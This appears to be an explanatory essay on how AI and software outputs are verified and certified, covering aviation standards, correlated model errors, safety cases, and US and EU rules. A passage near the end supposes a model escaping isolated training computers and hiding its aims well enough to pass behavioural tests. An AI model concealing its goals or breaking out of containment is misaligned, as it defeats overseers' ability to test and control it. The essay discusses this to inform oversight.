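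AI agents that act through software need a similar check before they do anything irreversible. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose a gate that approves the exact final form of an action, such as the amount and recipient of a bank transfer, and issues a single-use permission. They built a small version for transfers and tested it in 100 trials. In each trial, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded.

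Wu and colleagues caution that approval doesn't show that the evidence behind an action is true or that the action is what the user wanted. A convincing forged invoice could still get a fraudster paid. The gate also gives no protection if the agent can move money some other way.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

If an output has no certificate and no safe limit to enforce, a user may ask a second system and trust the answer if the two agree. Even Lean's checkers get some of their credibility this way. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages and argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

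In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind such arguments, that independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Of these, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million test inputs. If all 27 had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many.

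Some parts of the problem were harder than others, so students working separately made mistakes in the same places without copying each other. Separate versions are still useful because most failures affected only one version, but nobody can calculate the reliability of a group by multiplying its members' failure rates.

The worry is small for Lean, because its kernels are short and follow precise rules, but it is larger for language models, which learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time on a question with four options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different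 companies, so buying better models may not solve the problem.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time and both right 81%, so an answer they agree on has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If instead each model is wrong half the time when the other is wrong, an agreed answer has about a 5.6% chance of being wrong, so adding the second model removes less than half of the risk.

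Repeated checks of an output can all miss the same error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof that Liu and two colleagues produced with AI's help. Twelve rounds of checks using models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error, but OSVerify, a checking tool that Liu presents as one of his group's systems, found one. If each round had independently had an even chance of finding that error, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 times.

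OSVerify has one agent look for possible errors and another judge whether each is real. Liu reports a comparison on proofs of research-level problems, using a deliberately weak model and allowing each method to reject at most 5% of the correct proofs. A vote among 16 of the model's reviews caught 36% of the wrong proofs, and OSVerify caught 58%. A better procedure can therefore help more than extra votes, although OSVerify still missed 42% of the wrong proofs.

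As with a pseudo-oracle, disagreement between two programs is more useful than agreement. An employer could run two ranking programs and have recruiters look closely at applicants whom only one rates highly. But an applicant whom both rate badly may have the kind of CV that both misjudge.

### Why a hiring recommendation has no certificate

A certificate is useful when people agree on what makes an answer correct and can check it with less work than finding it. The applicant ranker meets neither condition. People don't agree on what "potential" means, and even if they did, confirming that one applicant has the most would mean comparing her with the other 199, which is the work the employer bought the program to avoid.

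Some parts of a recommendation are easy to check. If the program writes that an applicant managed twelve people for three years, a recruiter can phone her former employer. The hiring company could also require the program to quote a line from the CV for every claim, and use a simple script to confirm that the line is there. This would expose an invented degree, but it wouldn't show whether a real degree should count for more than ten years' experience.

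Checking ordinary prose has the same limitation. A lawyer can quickly check that a summary quotes a contract correctly, but she has to read the contract to find out whether the summary omits an important clause.

Even in mathematics, checking that a proof is correct does not establish the value of the result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been verified in Lean. Lean could in time check all 30 proofs, but mathematicians would still have to decide which theorems were worth knowing.

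## What certifiers accept when full testing is impossible

No test could last long enough to show that an airliner's software fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, but regulators still have to decide whether the aircraft may fly. Without enough direct evidence, they can refuse permission, restrict what a system may do, or accept evidence that its makers worked carefully.

Aviation authorities accept evidence of careful work on conventional software, but so far they restrict machine learning to less critical jobs. The European Union bans a few uses of AI and will let companies assess most other high-risk uses themselves. American rules for civilian agencies and for weapons require tests, but set no pass mark and let officials waive some safeguards.

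### Conventional aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for software on airliners, sorts software into levels by the worst harm its failure could cause. A failure at level A could destroy the aircraft, while a failure at level E would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

Many of these objectives link what the software should do to what it does. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that level A developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and trace all the code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

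Testers must also show how thoroughly their tests exercised the code. Suppose a program should sound a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level B, the tests must make this condition come out both true and false. Testing a low aircraft with its gear up and a high one with its gear down would satisfy that rule, but it wouldn't reveal that a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". At level A, testers must show that each half of the condition can change the result by itself. That requires testing a low aircraft with its gear down, and the mistake would then set off a false warning.

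None of this measures how often the software fails. The billion-hour target applies to failures of aircraft systems, and DO-178C states that meeting a level does not establish a failure rate for the software. Certifiers accept evidence about the development process because nobody can supply that rate.

The results have been good. Levy and Perl (2026), citing a 2011 paper, say in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial aircraft is recorded as having crashed because software certified under DO-178 failed. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, so the claim may still be literally true, but the requirements were dangerous. DO-178C is better at checking that software meets its requirements (verification) than at checking that the requirements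 are the right ones (validation).

Certifiers now also have evidence from decades of flights that the process usually produces reliable software, but they would lack such evidence for a new process designed for a new kind of software.

### Why machine learning does not fit

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for companies that make helicopters and aircraft electronics, explain why learned components don't fit this scheme. Developers specify much of a neural network's behaviour through examples, which training turns into millions of numbers. Nobody can tell which numbers carry out a particular requirement, or which requirement a particular number serves.

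The coverage rules also fail for neural networks. Ordinary code has branches that a test may never reach, but every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about whether the network works correctly.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to replace the missing links with what it calls learning assurance, which means evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. ED-324, a draft standard from a joint European and American working group, takes a similar approach. Simplified, the process goes like this:

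1. Developers state what the component must do and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. They collect data that represent those conditions, check the data's quality and set some aside for testing.
3. They train the model and test it on the data they set aside.
4. They freeze the model, install it on the aircraft's own hardware and check that it still performs as it did before.
5. They test the whole system in the usual way.

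The second step depends on the first, because nobody can judge whether data are representative without knowing what they should represent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA for making these operating conditions central without giving developers further guidance on how to define them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic worry, that ED-324 concentrates on how developers work and says too little about the model they produce. The FAA wants evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. This seems right, at least for now, because evidence of a good process is persuasive when earlier products of the same process have done well, and hardly any aircraft have flown with software trained this way.

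### The restrictions on learned components

Both authorities have responded by keeping machine learning out of functions whose failure would be most dangerous. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components are below levels A and B and are fully trained before use. The first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected this edition in mid-2026, while Zietsman gives a target of December 2026.

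The FAA began with a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a level D function, since a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. The FAA agreed with the company on what evidence would be enough, and didn't relax any requirement because the network was only a small part of a larger system.

EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, translates the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into specifications for aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA wants to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. In June 2026, EASA published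 draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no human present (EASA, 2026), but this is still far from permission to use them.

EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that AI tools may not need separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. A program that suggests how to route the wiring in a new aircraft might qualify if engineers check every route. Certificates for mathematical answers rely on the same principle, which cannot be applied to a tool whose outputs nobody can check.

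### A network that carries a list of its mistakes

Another way to win approval is to choose a task that can be checked completely. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu relies on a table that gives the right advice for each situation it lists. Even a heavily reduced version of the table is over 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can imitate the table in far less space, but it makes some mistakes.

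Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied a remedy on two simplified systems of this kind. They ran the network on every situation in the table and stored the right answer for each one it got wrong. In flight, the computer checks this list of corrections first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The networks in the best designs got at least 97% of situations right. With the corrections, the system matched the table every time and took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

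This guarantee holds however poor the network is, since a worse network only makes the list longer. But it requires already having the right answer for every listed situation, which nobody has for a camera that looks for runways, let alone for a program that ranks job applicants. The check also covers only the exact situations in the table, and real aircraft will often be somewhere between them. If the table contains bad advice, the combined system will repeat it.

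### American government decisions

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers AI in civilian agencies. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The applicant ranker would probably count as high-impact if an agency used it to screen people for government jobs.

Before using such a system, the agency must assess its impact and test it in a way that reflects what is likely to happen in real use. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train its staff and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and must stop using systems that don't meet the requirements.

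The memorandum sets no minimum level of performance. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may test it by sending it queries or by asking the vendor to run the agency's data through it. If the agency has no suitable measure of the expected benefit, it may use qualitative analysis instead. An agency could probably meet these terms for the applicant ranker without learning whether the people ranked highest had the most potential.

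Two exceptions weaken the rule further. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or interfere with critical operations. This waiver could protect the very systems that the agency has come to depend on without testing. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt under certain conditions, which is easy to defend because a limited trial may be the only way to get the evidence the memorandum requires.

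### What the European Union bans and what it postpones

The EU AI Act is one of the few laws that ban a technology partly because nobody has shown that it works. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, cite "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person may not always express an emotion the same way.

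The recitals mention the imbalance of power at work and in education as well as doubts about the science. Those doubts can't be the whole reason for the ban, because the Act allows the same technology in shops, where it counts as high-risk. A shopper who dislikes being scanned can go elsewhere more easily than an employee can. The law therefore bans the technology where the evidence for it is weak and the people being scanned have little power to refuse.

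The Act also makes a distinction much like Robbins's between descriptions and evaluations. Under the Act, a system that reports that somebody is smiling counts as recognising emotions only if it uses the smile to infer that the person is happy.

Article 9 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, to test them before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developers have defined beforehand. Article 15 requires the systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions. But the Act doesn't say what accuracy is appropriate for hiring systems, and their developers can assess their own compliance. The seller of the applicant ranker might declare its accuracy as 90% agreement with past recruiters, but buyers couldn't judge its efficacy from that figure.

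These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the hiring duties apply, an employer in the EU can buy a ranker that nobody has tested under the Act, though it already cannot buy one that claims to read applicants' emotions from their faces.

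### Weapons

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to undergo rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests. The tests must show that the weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. A weapon must be tested again if training or an update changes how it behaves.

Parnas would probably have said that no national missile shield could pass such a test, because the enemy keeps its best countermeasures secret. Testers can have their own experts play the enemy, but the directive sets no threshold for how good this substitute must be. Senior officials decide, once before development and again before the weapon enters service, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive their review when there is urgent military need. The directive also exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks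 from this review, though such attacks are among the hardest to stage in a test.

Another clause requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask a person before continuing. This operating limit would help even if the tests missed something, and engineers can test whether a weapon stops at a boundary much more easily than whether it will choose the right targets in a war.

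### Safety cases

In each of these regimes somebody must judge whether an assortment of tests, proofs and records is enough. A safety case makes that judgement easier to examine because it sets out how the evidence is supposed to support the conclusion. For the warehouse robot that brakes when something comes too close, it might begin like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will not run into anyone walking in the warehouse |
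| Argument | It brakes whenever a person is within 8.7 metres, and it can always stop within that distance if the person walks at up to 1.5 metres per second |
| Evidence | The stopping-distance calculation, brake tests with a full load, and tests of the sensor in poor light |

A critic can now ask about someone running at 4 metres per second, who would cover about 9 metres while the robot stopped, or about someone who steps out from behind a shelf. The engineers must then add evidence, slow the robot down or narrow the claim. Without the written argument, the critic might have seen only the results of successful brake tests.

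Industries such as offshore oil have used safety cases for decades. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, asks developers to produce one. It lists many hazards that developers must consider, but doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. It also requires developers to keep measuring whether their claims hold once the vehicles are on the road. If a company's argument assumes that its cars notice cyclists at least 50 metres away, for example, the company should count how often they don't.

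In September 2026 OpenAI called for a rule that developers must make a safety case before frontier training continues. The rule's effect would depend on which arguments a safety case may use. A developer might argue that a model can't do serious damage during training because the computers it runs on have no connection to the outside world. Independent experts could test that claim by trying to break out. An argument that the model doesn't want to cause damage would need evidence that behavioural tests can't yet provide, since a model that hid its aims well enough would pass them.

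It would also matter who reads the safety case. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first is the best current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. So for now, anyone judging a developer's safety case would have to take some of its evidence on trust.

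### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because somebody whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and may not notice reasons for doubt. She thought engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. She also complained that there was little good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

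The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and the people who prepared it were supposed to look for this sort of hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that they had missed it, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". They had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

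Defenders reply that this was a bad safety case, and a good one has to include the strongest objections to its own claims. Some methods require authors to list reasons each step might fail and answer every one. Regulators can also pay a separate team to attack the case, with no reward for approving it. Both measures should help, though people who write their own objections may choose ones they can answer.

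A better defence of safety cases is that the alternatives also involve arguments, which are harder to see. DO-178C never explains why meeting its 71 objectives should make software safe. In 2015 the NASA researcher Michael Holloway tried to reconstruct the argument its writers must have had in mind. An engineer who follows such a standard can be as complacent as one who writes a safety case, and a critic has less to attack. The Nimrod review could identify errors in the aircraft's safety case partly because the reasoning was written down.

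Learned systems have no established list of objectives for developers to meet, so developers will have to argue that their evidence is sufficient. They should make this argument in writing, and someone who would benefit from finding a mistake should read it.

### Fixing an acceptable failure rate in public

Levy and Perl think regulators should require a numerical limit on risk instead. They complain that laws such as the AI Act require risk to be acceptable without saying how much risk is acceptable. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer then tests the system by sampling, and the system gets a certificate only if the upper limit on its estimated failure rate is below that probability.

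The first stage is more valuable. Engineers can't work out from a car's design how many deaths are tolerable, and at present the developer often decides this without telling anyone. Levy and Perl compare this decision to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for faster travel. A published number would let people object before the system is in use. Anyone with access to the system could also repeat the test and might show that the certificate is wrong, which is hard to do with a document describing good management.

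The second stage is much weaker. The method takes a picture that a network has classified correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would make the network fail. After repeating this for many pictures, it averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

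Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, but they report no measurements. They calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, a tester would need about 2.3 billion billion pictures, which would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second.

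The bell curve is also a problem. On that curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while a thousand altered copies will rarely include anything beyond three or four. The estimate therefore assumes that the curve keeps its shape far outside the data. In the best check so far, on the small ACAS Xu networks, the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities. That is good for many purposes, but an error of one percentage point would be 10 million times the braking system's allowance.

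The method also starts only from pictures that the network classified correctly. If the network misses a pedestrian in perfect conditions, the method doesn't count the error, so a developer would have to measure ordinary mistakes separately. Levy and Perl acknowledge other gaps, including unfamiliar conditions, deliberate attacks and unfairness, and that the bell curve the method requires often doesn't appear with language models.

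Regulators could adopt the first stage without the second. If the maximum failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a tester could count failures without assuming a bell curve, and would need about 4,600 independent trials with no failures to reach 99% confidence. No sampling method can verify a rate of one in a billion, so a regulator who published that number would still have to rely on limits, proofs or evidence of process.

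A public number also requires a definition of failure. For the applicant ranker, the authority could limit how often a trivial change to a CV, such as a different font, alters an applicant's score. But to certify that the ranker picks good employees, the authority would first have to define a good employee.
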